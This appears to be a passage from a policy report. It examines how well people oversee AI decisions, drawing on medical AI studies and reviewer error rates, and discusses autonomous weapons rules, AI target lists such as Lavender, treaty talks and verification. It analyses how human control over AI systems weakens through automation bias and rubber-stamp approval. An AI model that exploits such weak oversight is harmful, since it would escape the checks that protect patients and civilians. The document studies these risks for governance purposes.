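A reviewer may also lose skill once a machine does part of the work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that points out possible growths. They compared 1,443 examinations, all done without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the change and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after it. The rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth, though Bengio and colleagues describe the fall as approximately 6 per cent. The study was not randomised, so some of the fall may have other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients.

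A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. They counted polyps of at least five millimetres instead of adenomas. The six experienced doctors found at least one such polyp in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using the AI and in 27.2 per cent after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had the AI. After they stopped using it, they did no better or worse than at the start, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

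The Norwegian trial is the more careful of the two studies because it followed the same doctors through every phase, but it was small. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, close to the fall in Poland. Neither study included doctors who had never worked without AI, who are the most likely to lack the skill altogether.

### When review adds errors

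Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of the wrong ones lets 6 through, and one who catches 35 per cent lets 13 through. But reviewers also overturn some correct recommendations. Overturning 1 per cent of the 980 correct ones adds about 10 errors, and overturning 2 per cent adds about 20.

| Reviewer (illustrative figures) | Wrong recommendations let through | Correct recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions in total |
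|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Catches 70%, overturns 1% of correct ones | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Catches 70%, overturns 2% of correct ones | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Catches 35%, overturns 1% of correct ones | 13 | 10 | 23 |

Review lowers the total number of wrong decisions only if the reviewer catches more wrong recommendations than she overturns correct ones. A reviewer who catches 14 of the 20 errors must overturn less than about 1.4 per cent of the correct recommendations. If the software improves until only 2 in 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and she still catches 70 per cent of the errors, that limit falls to about 0.14 per cent. A more accurate system is therefore harder for a person to improve on. She is also likely to check it less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate.

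In experiments, adding a person to an AI system has not reliably improved decisions. Recchia and colleagues summarise an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, although the more recent studies showed no overall difference. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions. Adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better than people, but the combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI.

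The total is the right measure only if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If letting a wrong recommendation through is ten times as bad as overturning a correct one, even the weakest reviewer in the table is worth having, because the harm falls from 200 units to 140. Human approval therefore works best where wrongly refusing a recommendation does little harm. When software proposes to deny care, wrongly overruling it costs the insurer some money, but wrongly agreeing may kill the patient. A ventilator is different, because needlessly refusing to let it adjust a patient's breathing can also kill.

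### What a reviewer needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four requirements for effective oversight, taken from earlier work. The overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of herself (not exhausted, for instance), and want to do the job properly. An organisation must spend money to meet these requirements, much of which pays for time.

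Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. More time would probably have helped. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who took longer let fewer errors through, but they also rejected more correct figures.

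The person approving a decision must be competent enough to catch errors that are hard to see. In the study by Beck and colleagues, workers could compare digits, but most of them missed errors that they could only have spotted by understanding the rules. In a hospital, an experienced clerk might notice a misplaced decimal point in a dose but fail to see that the drug is wrong for a patient with failing kidneys.

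The reviewer also needs information from outside the system she is checking. A doctor who reads only the software's summary of a file cannot notice what the summary leaves out. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more if they see its recommendation before forming their own view. An organisation could therefore have the doctor record her decision before she sees the software's. This would remove much of the time saving that made the software attractive, which is probably why managers resist it.

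The reviewer must also be able to refuse without being penalised, and extra work counts as a penalty. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a page of justification, the organisation is discouraging refusals. It could ask for a short reason in both cases, or have someone else complete the paperwork after a refusal.

Where these conditions cannot be met, approving each decision is the wrong job for a person. Nobody can usefully approve a car's braking, for example, because the decision takes a fraction of a second. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single outputs from what they call systemic oversight, in which someone monitors results over days or weeks and has the system retrained or redesigned. A hospital may prevent more deaths by having someone study a month of outcomes than by requiring a person to approve every dose.

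### Testing the reviewers

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some, a method Bengio and colleagues mention as "reliance drills". Managers mix wrong recommendations with the real ones, count how many of the wrong ones the reviewers approve, and stop those from reaching a patient. A small drill gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could be between about 46 and 88 per cent. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 79 per cent.

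The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. In a drill with only typing mistakes, the workers studied by Beck and colleagues would have scored 82 per cent, although they missed more than two-thirds of the errors that broke the rules. Planting errors too often can also distort the score, because reviewers who meet one every few minutes are likely to be more alert than on an ordinary day.

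To measure how often reviewers overrule correct recommendations, which planted errors do not reveal, an organisation can record each reviewer's decision before and after she sees the AI's output and compare both with the right answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows that the result depends heavily on who supplies the right answer. In the study, 51 people judged medical images before and after seeing the AI's output. By the dataset's original labels, the output changed 184 wrong answers to right and 59 right answers to wrong, raising accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. When the researchers scored the 27 unambiguous images against an independent radiological standard, the output had changed 61 wrong answers to right and 40 right answers to wrong, a gain of 1.5 points. A hospital that grades its reviewers against labels containing the same mistakes as its AI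 will overestimate how much the AI helps, and will count some justified refusals as errors.

### People also err without a machine

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that unaided people make many fatal mistakes. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026, gives them good evidence. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI support, though that difference could be due to chance.

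Unaided judges' decisions could also be improved. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. The study's simulations suggested that following an algorithm could reduce crime by up to a quarter, or greatly reduce the number of people jailed. However, the courtroom trial, which used a simpler program and left the final decision to judges, found no improvement.

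The reply holds if somebody has compared results with and without the system, under the conditions in which people will use it, and found that using it leads to less harm overall. The Swedish trial comes close to this and is a strong argument for using AI in breast screening. Withholding such a system because it sometimes errs would leave more cancers undetected. But the trial does not show that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. A radiologist using AI can outperform two radiologists even if she rarely corrects it, so a hospital that relies on her corrections still has to test whether she makes them.

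Armies would find such a comparison much harder to make. A screening programme can follow its patients for years and learn which cancers it missed, but an army often cannot establish who was killed in a strike, regardless of whether an officer or a machine chose the target.

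## What limits apply to weapons that select their own targets?

The law of war applies to every weapon. States have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but for now each army largely sets its own limits. The American rules are public and detailed, so outsiders can examine what they require and omit.

### Weapons already in use

Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find enemy radars by their emissions and destroy them without anyone choosing the particular radar. Just Security's July 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The Harpy searches for one kind of signal, so it is unlikely to mistake a bus for a target, but it cannot identify people standing next to the radar.

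A 2021 United Nations report described how Libyan government forces had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish strike drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its targets, but its manufacturer, STM, maintains that a human operator carries out such strikes. The lack of a data link doesn't settle the matter, because an operator can select a target and leave the drone to finish the attack after it loses contact.

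Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous weapon. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets under radio jamming without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, contradicts itself on whether Russia has fielded fully autonomous weapons. It states in one passage that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy, although Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The wreckage from Zaporizhzhia supports the second claim, at least for choosing a target on arrival, but that evidence also comes from the Ukrainian side.

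Other weapons could act alone, but their users do not let them. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as needing only a supervisor. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether each attack goes ahead. An army could drop that limit without buying a new drone. Just Security found no report of the United States deploying a fully autonomous weapon for attack, but it also found no direct statement from the Pentagon denying that it does so.

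### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too broad to count.

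With both kinds of weapon, the people in charge must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define that phrase. In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive does not require human approval for each attack, or even human supervision of every weapon, although NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Pentagon official said in June 2026 that a human operator had always been "in the loop" under the directive. A commander who establishes that only enemy armour is in a valley, and then sends a drone to hunt there for an hour, may have exercised appropriate judgment even if nobody sees what the drone attacks.

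The directive is much more specific about procedure. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. A second review is required before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon can keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off the attack or obtain further input from an operator. By the second review, lawyers must have reviewed the weapon, testers must have assessed it under realistic conditions that include enemy countermeasures, and programmers must have shown that they can correct unintended behaviour quickly.

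A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially. Someone in the department has to decide which changes are substantial, and this is as hard to judge for a retrained weapon as for a retrained car.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided they target equipment and not people. So are non-lethal weapons that disable equipment without physical force, for instance by jamming it. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

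The exemption for defensive weapons is easy to justify, but the word "equipment" protects people less than it seems to, because a military aircraft counts as equipment even with a crew aboard. In 2003, Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen while defending troops against missiles, the kind of task the exemption covers.

The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon outright. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision and a co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. That criticism is fair if the purpose is to keep machines from choosing whom to kill. The directive is more useful for stopping a badly tested weapon from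 reaching the troops, because it specifies which officials must approve a weapon and what they must check.

Even so, the Pentagon approves the weapons it wants, grants the waivers and can rewrite the rules. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that some weapons and other AI projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Independent testing is also limited. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Defense News) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon's operational testing office was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 fast-track weapons programmes. Those figures cover weapons of every kind, so they do not show how many autonomous weapons the office was not overseeing.

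### A revision and a bill

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. There was no sign of a published revision by early December. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, but the Pentagon may have issued a revision without releasing it.

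The memorandum describes the revision only in general terms. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. It also provides for a classified annex, so some of the rules may stay secret. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he feared that the Pentagon would change its policy without thinking through the consequences. Horowitz was less worried because he expects the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, but he would like Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law.

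The Senate Armed Services Committee had begun to do so that same month. On 10 June it finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which included a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) summarises the framework and notes that the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft included much of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the proposal aimed to keep lethal force under human authority.

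| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's draft (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", undefined | The same phrase, plus "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Supervision | Not required for every weapon | Systems must allow operators to supervise them |
| Stopping an attack | The weapon breaks off or seeks operator input if it cannot stay within the intended time and area | A means of intervening or terminating, and a fail-safe that enables manual control |
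| Records | Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data sources | Systems must keep records of target-selection data and logic |
| Incidents | Data collection after initial operational testing, as the testing director orders | A central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Who can change the rule | The Pentagon | Congress |

Read strictly, the draft would rule out a drone with no radio link, because nobody could supervise it or take manual control. The directive would permit such a drone if it could stay within its area and break off an attack by itself. The draft's effect would therefore depend largely on whether the Pentagon could satisfy the supervision requirement with a link that works at launch but fails under jamming. Record-keeping would also be a problem without a working link, because a drone that explodes on its target destroys any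 data it has not already transmitted.

The incident repository may matter more than any other item in the draft. After the Therac-25's early accidents, its manufacturer told a hospital that it knew of no similar cases, and armies have even stronger reasons to keep their accidents secret. A shared record would let units learn from each other's near misses. But the draft assigns the testing office to check that weapons work as intended, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

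The House passed its own version of the bill on 22 July. Negotiators then agreed on a joint text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. The joint text was not yet law when it was released. Because negotiators can rewrite or drop a committee's proposals, the June framework is good evidence of what senators from both parties would accept, but not of what the Pentagon will have to do.

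The Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command at initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authorities, according to the memo. The Pentagon's existing group for autonomous warfare began with 225 million dollars in late 2025, and CSIS puts the request for fiscal 2027 at roughly 54 billion. If Congress provides close to that sum, any later limit will apply to weapons that the forces have already bought and trained with, which is the situation Collingridge warned about.

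### Software that proposes targets

An army can let AI choose most of its targets without owning any autonomous weapons. Software compiles a list of people or buildings, an officer approves each entry, and an aircraft drops an ordinary bomb. Directive 3000.09 does not cover systems that are not weapons, and its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon explicitly allows software to suggest and rank targets as long as an operator makes the decision. The officer's approval keeps the arrangement out of the autonomous category even if the officer gives it little thought.

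The best-documented example comes from Gaza. In an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers said that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the officers, the army knew from a sample that about one in ten of those marked had little or no connection to a militant group. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

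If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the people on the list were there by mistake. At 20 seconds each, a single officer could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check might have revealed that a woman was using a suspect's phone, but it could not have cleared a policeman or rescue worker whose pattern of calls resembled a militant's. Abraham's sources mentioned this kind of misidentification as a known error. They also said that the army preferred unguided bombs for junior suspects. The American directive excludes unguided munitions, so a rule modelled on it would not have covered those bombs.

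Less is known about the American war in Iran in 2026. NOTUS reported that Anthropic's model Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but each decision could have taken longer, because many people can review targets at once and planners may have prepared some targets before the war. Seven people working around the clock could have spent ten minutes on each target, and 42 could have spent an hour. To judge whether the approvals were meaningful, Congress would need to know how many reviewers there were, how long they took and how many targets they rejected.

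American forces also mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. AI's role is unclear. A longer review might not have caught the error if the reviewer had consulted the same database, but a recent photograph of the building might have helped. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

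CSIS would redefine an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would cover a command program that sends out drones by itself, and the technology may well be heading that way. Read literally, though, the definition would still exclude Lavender, because an officer intervened each time. The House Armed Services Committee came closer to covering it with a provision that would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate draft would forbid planning attacks with AI unless people exercised appropriate judgment, but NOTUS points out that the draft does not specify what that judgment would involve.

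A useful limit would have to regulate how officers approve targets. An army could cap the number of targets one officer may approve in a shift, require evidence for each target from a source the software did not use, and plant false targets in the list to see how many of them officers approve. These rules would not need a new definition of a weapon, but they would slow the process, and speed is a large part of why armies want the software.

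### Predictability and the law of war

Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that nobody can foresee what such a weapon will do outside its tests. The problem is worse in war than on the road because the enemy deliberately creates unfamiliar situations with decoys, camouflage and false signals. By the 3/n rule, a weapon that makes no wrongful attack in 300 trials could still make one in every 100 under the same conditions, and the rate could be higher if the enemy changes its camouflage after the trials.

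The objection is strong against a drone that searches a town for armed men and much weaker against a Harpy. It also weakens as the weapon's permitted area and operating time shrink, because a drone can meet few surprises in ten minutes over a square kilometre of open sea. Opponents would reply that commanders under pressure tend to widen these limits, and the directive's definitions set no maximum area or duration.

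The legal argument rests mainly on two rules. Distinction requires an army to direct its attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Recognition software can do part of what distinction requires, such as identifying a tank. It is much harder to tell whether the tank's crew is trying to surrender, or whether a man with a rifle is a soldier or a farmer. To judge proportionality, the software would also need to estimate how much destroying that particular tank would help the campaign that day.

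Defenders reply that the law binds the commander, who can make both judgments before launch. That works while the facts stay the same. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one. Suppose some have stopped in a village. Nobody has weighed the risk to civilians there, because the commander assessed an attack in an open field. The commander's judgment can therefore cover a short flight against a fixed target, but not a long search in a populated area.

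### Who is responsible for a wrongful death?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if somebody is responsible for the deaths it causes. He considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills someone. Blaming the programmers may be unfair because they may have warned of the weapon's limits, and they cannot predict every choice of a system that learns. The commander did not pick the target, so blaming him becomes less fair the more the weapon decides for itself. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, whom their commanders cannot fully control and who are not fully responsible for what they do. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

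Sparrow's argument applies better to a machine that reasons about its goals than to the drones now in use. The people who trained the Zaporizhzhia drones to recognise propane tanks and those who sent them to a petrol station chose most of what happened there. Commanders accept responsibility for other weapons whose exact effects they cannot foresee, such as artillery. Sparrow's responsibility gap would arise if a weapon did something that neither its training nor its orders made likely, which a learning system can do.

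War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so criminal law does not cover some mistaken killings. A commander who reasonably trusts a well-tested weapon commits no crime if it hits the wrong target, just as a pilot commits no crime by honestly mistaking a wedding for a military convoy. Autonomous weapons may widen this gap by causing more deaths that nobody intended. A state can narrow it by holding commanders responsible for launching a weapon without adequate information, and by compensating victims without finding anyone guilty.

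The Pentagon holds the operator and the chain of command responsible, never the software. This may be unfair to an officer who has 20 seconds per name, since she is responsible on paper for errors she had no real chance of catching. Sparrow's worry therefore also applies to target lists, even though a person approves every strike.

### Jamming, speed and accuracy

Supporters of autonomy point first to jamming. Most drones depend on a constant link to an operator, and CSIS notes that they crash or drift off course when an enemy cuts it. This is a serious military problem, but solving it does not always require a weapon that selects its own targets. In June 2025, Ukrainian operators attacked airfields deep inside Russia with drones that could continue after losing their signal, but people had chosen the target groups. Jamming therefore justifies letting a drone finish an attack that a person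 has begun. It can justify letting the drone choose its target only when the target moves and nobody can identify it before contact is lost. Such cases exist, especially at long range, but they are much more limited than the general argument about jamming suggests.

Saving labour is a less prominent argument for letting weapons select their own targets, and perhaps a stronger one. CSIS estimates that a small attack drone in Ukraine needs three to six people for each strike, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. An army short of soldiers would gain a great deal if one person could direct fifty drones. But that person could not examine fifty targets at once, so most of the saving would come from giving up human review of each target.

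The need for speed is a convincing reason to let defensive weapons select their own targets. An anti-ship missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers 25 kilometres in under 40 seconds, and a ship may face several at once. Waiting for human approval could kill everyone aboard. But an army that plans an attack usually chooses when to begin, so it usually has time to check its targets. Some targets do appear only briefly, and a few of them will escape while someone checks.

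Machines might also make fewer mistakes, because they do not tire or panic the way the crew of the Vincennes did when it rejected a correct identification. The White House memorandum predicts that AI will enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. Nobody has shown this for autonomous weapons in combat, and a lower error rate would not by itself guarantee fewer wrong strikes. Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes, of which 10 per cent hit the wrong target. If software halves the error rate but makes strikes so easy that the army carries out 3,000, wrong strikes rise from 100 to 150. To prove that autonomy saves civilians, an army would have to record how each weapon classified its target, find out afterwards who was there, and publish the totals as well as the rates.

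## What have states agreed about autonomous weapons and nuclear launch?

No treaty requires armies to publish such figures, and none deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026 governments gave themselves two more years to write a text on these weapons, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. More governments accept that a person should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but their promises mostly leave open what machines may do before that decision.

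### A convention in which any member can object

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that 128 states have joined. Its bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, one for each type of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it. Members last adopted a protocol in 2003, on explosives left behind after a war, as Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a protocol, a mandate to negotiate one, or even a meeting's agenda.

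Members have nevertheless used this forum to ban a weapon before anyone used it in war. In 1995 they adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. By May 2026, 111 states had joined it, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The precedent is encouraging, but blinding lasers were easier to give up than autonomous weapons. Few armies' plans depended on them, and the protocol let armies keep the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs. A blinding laser is also a separate device, while autonomy may be one setting in a drone that an army would own anyway.

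### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Between 2024 and 2026 a group of government experts worked out the elements of a possible agreement. Their report of 4 September 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. A weapon falls outside the description if the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, specifies that setting general parameters for a target is not enough to exclude a weapon.

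Applying the description is harder. Whether it covers the Zaporizhzhia drones depends on whether the "specific target" was the petrol station or the propane tanks.

The experts agreed that states should use autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and duration, and be able to stop them where feasible. They also called for measures against automation bias and agreed that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. But they added no prohibitions beyond those already in the law of war.

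A review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November had to decide what to do with this text. The positions were far apart.

| | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador and a committee chair | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
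| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal force is left open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians. Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons, Jurist reports. The American point about flexibility has some force, since a treaty that described today's software would soon be out of date. But a treaty can instead limit where a weapon may search and for how long, whatever software it uses. Governments can also abandon a non-binding document as quickly as they can update it.

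Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the final bargaining lasted until early on Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how negotiators cut back the text. At about two in the morning, the experts' task in the draft was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the task was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings, but the adopted text supports his main point.

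The experts will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for another ten days in 2028. They will then recommend whether members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Moving from the elements of an instrument to the instrument itself is some progress. But the experts also work by consensus, so any state that blocked negotiations in November can block a binding recommendation in 2028.

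### What the votes and counts measure

On 29 October, three weeks before the conference ended, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution on these weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained. The resolution called on CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" but did not specify that the instrument be binding, so a government that wanted only voluntary guidelines could vote for it. The vote shows that most governments wanted the talks to move on, but not that they accepted a ban.

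*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published by Stop Killer Robots, gives a count from the middle of the November conference that is closer to a measure of support for a treaty. Jurist, however, describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, and being open to talks commits a government to little. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Because the two counts measured different things, the gap between them is not evidence that 28 governments changed their minds in three months.

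These counts don't show which states a ban would bind. The five opponents and China include countries that make several of the autonomous weapons now in use, and states without such weapons give up little by supporting a ban.

### The Red Cross proposal

The best-developed proposal for a treaty comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross. In a March 2026 paper, it proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, as well as those designed or used to target people directly (ICRC, 2026). All other autonomous weapons would be restricted.

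An army could use other autonomous weapons only against certain types of target, for a limited time, and in a limited area with no civilians or civilian objects present. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene in time and deactivate it. Where necessary, the weapon would have to destroy or neutralise itself.

Under these rules an army could still use a Harpy against a radar in open desert if somebody supervised it, but not against a radar on the roof of a block of flats. A drone that searched a trench for soldiers would be illegal everywhere. The Zaporizhzhia drones might not violate the ban on targeting people, since they apparently looked for tanks of gas, but an army could not send them to a working petrol station in a city.

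The ban on targeting people has a practical basis as well as an ethical one. A soldier can surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and an attacker is then forbidden to kill him, but software can easily miss the change. Vehicles stop being lawful targets less often. The word "directly" leaves a large gap, because a drone that hunts lorries also kills their drivers. Much of the killing in a land war is of infantry, which makes the ban important but also means armies will resist it. An autonomous drone that could attack only equipment would be of limited use against an assault on foot, although a remotely operated drone could still attack the soldiers.

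The scope of the ban on unpredictable weapons depends on how the word "sufficiently" is read. A strict reading would ban almost every modern recognition system, because nobody can fully explain why a neural network classifies an image as a tank. Under a loose reading, a manufacturer could satisfy the rule with a few successful demonstrations. A treaty could replace the word with a test, such as requiring a weapon to show fewer than one wrongful attack in 1,000 under stated conditions. By the 3/n rule, that would take about 3,000 trials without a wrongful attack, repeated after any significant software change. This is feasible in simulation but expensive with real drones.

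Neither ban is in the experts' September text. In its comments on the draft, ICRC (2026) endorsed the elements as a strong enough basis for negotiations but called additional prohibitions and restrictions indispensable. Without them, a treaty would largely repeat existing law, although the limits on area and duration could still be valuable if states made them numerical.

### How would anyone check?

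Arms control is easiest when inspectors can count objects that are hard to hide, such as tanks and missile silos. Autonomous weapons are much harder to count. A drone with a camera, a computer and a radio may wait for an operator's approval before it attacks. If a technician changes one setting, the same drone attacks as soon as its software recognises a target. The drone looks the same from the outside, and the technician can change the setting back before an inspector arrives.

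Wreckage can show that a drone had no supervisor if it had no means of receiving commands, which is why the missing antennas in Zaporizhzhia matter. Investigators also have to rule out a cable, because both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail an optical fibre and need no antenna. Finding a working radio in the wreck reveals little about whether anybody used it.

Logs could fill that gap. In a 2013 working paper, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep sealed records of every attack, including the evidence that a person authorised it. The army would keep the record secret but give an international body its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents. If investigators later questioned an attack, the army would show them the record, and they would recalculate the code. Any alteration since the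 attack would produce a different code.

This cleverly reconciles secrecy with later checks and needs no new technology. However, the fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the record since the army submitted the code. If the software wrote "approved by operator" when no operator was there, the false record would pass. An army could also leave out an attack. Investigators would have to compare the logs with other evidence, such as wreckage, intercepted radio signals and the number of witnessed attacks. The drone would have to transmit its record before impact, or the control station would have to keep one, which brings back the problem of jamming.

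Inspections of factories and bases could establish what a type of drone can do. Inspectors might check that every drone has a receiver, a self-destruct mechanism and a battery too small for long searches. They could learn little from reading the software, since the army might load another version the next day. A government would also have good reason to refuse to share it, because knowing how a drone recognises tanks would help an enemy disguise them.

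Inspectors could test a drone by cutting its control link and seeing whether it attacks a dummy target. An attack would prove that the drone can act alone. If it didn't attack, they would know only how it behaves with the software installed that day. Tests are therefore much better at helping an army keep to a limit it accepts than at catching an army that is breaking one. A careful army needs such tests anyway, to find out whether its own drones will stay inside the permitted area.

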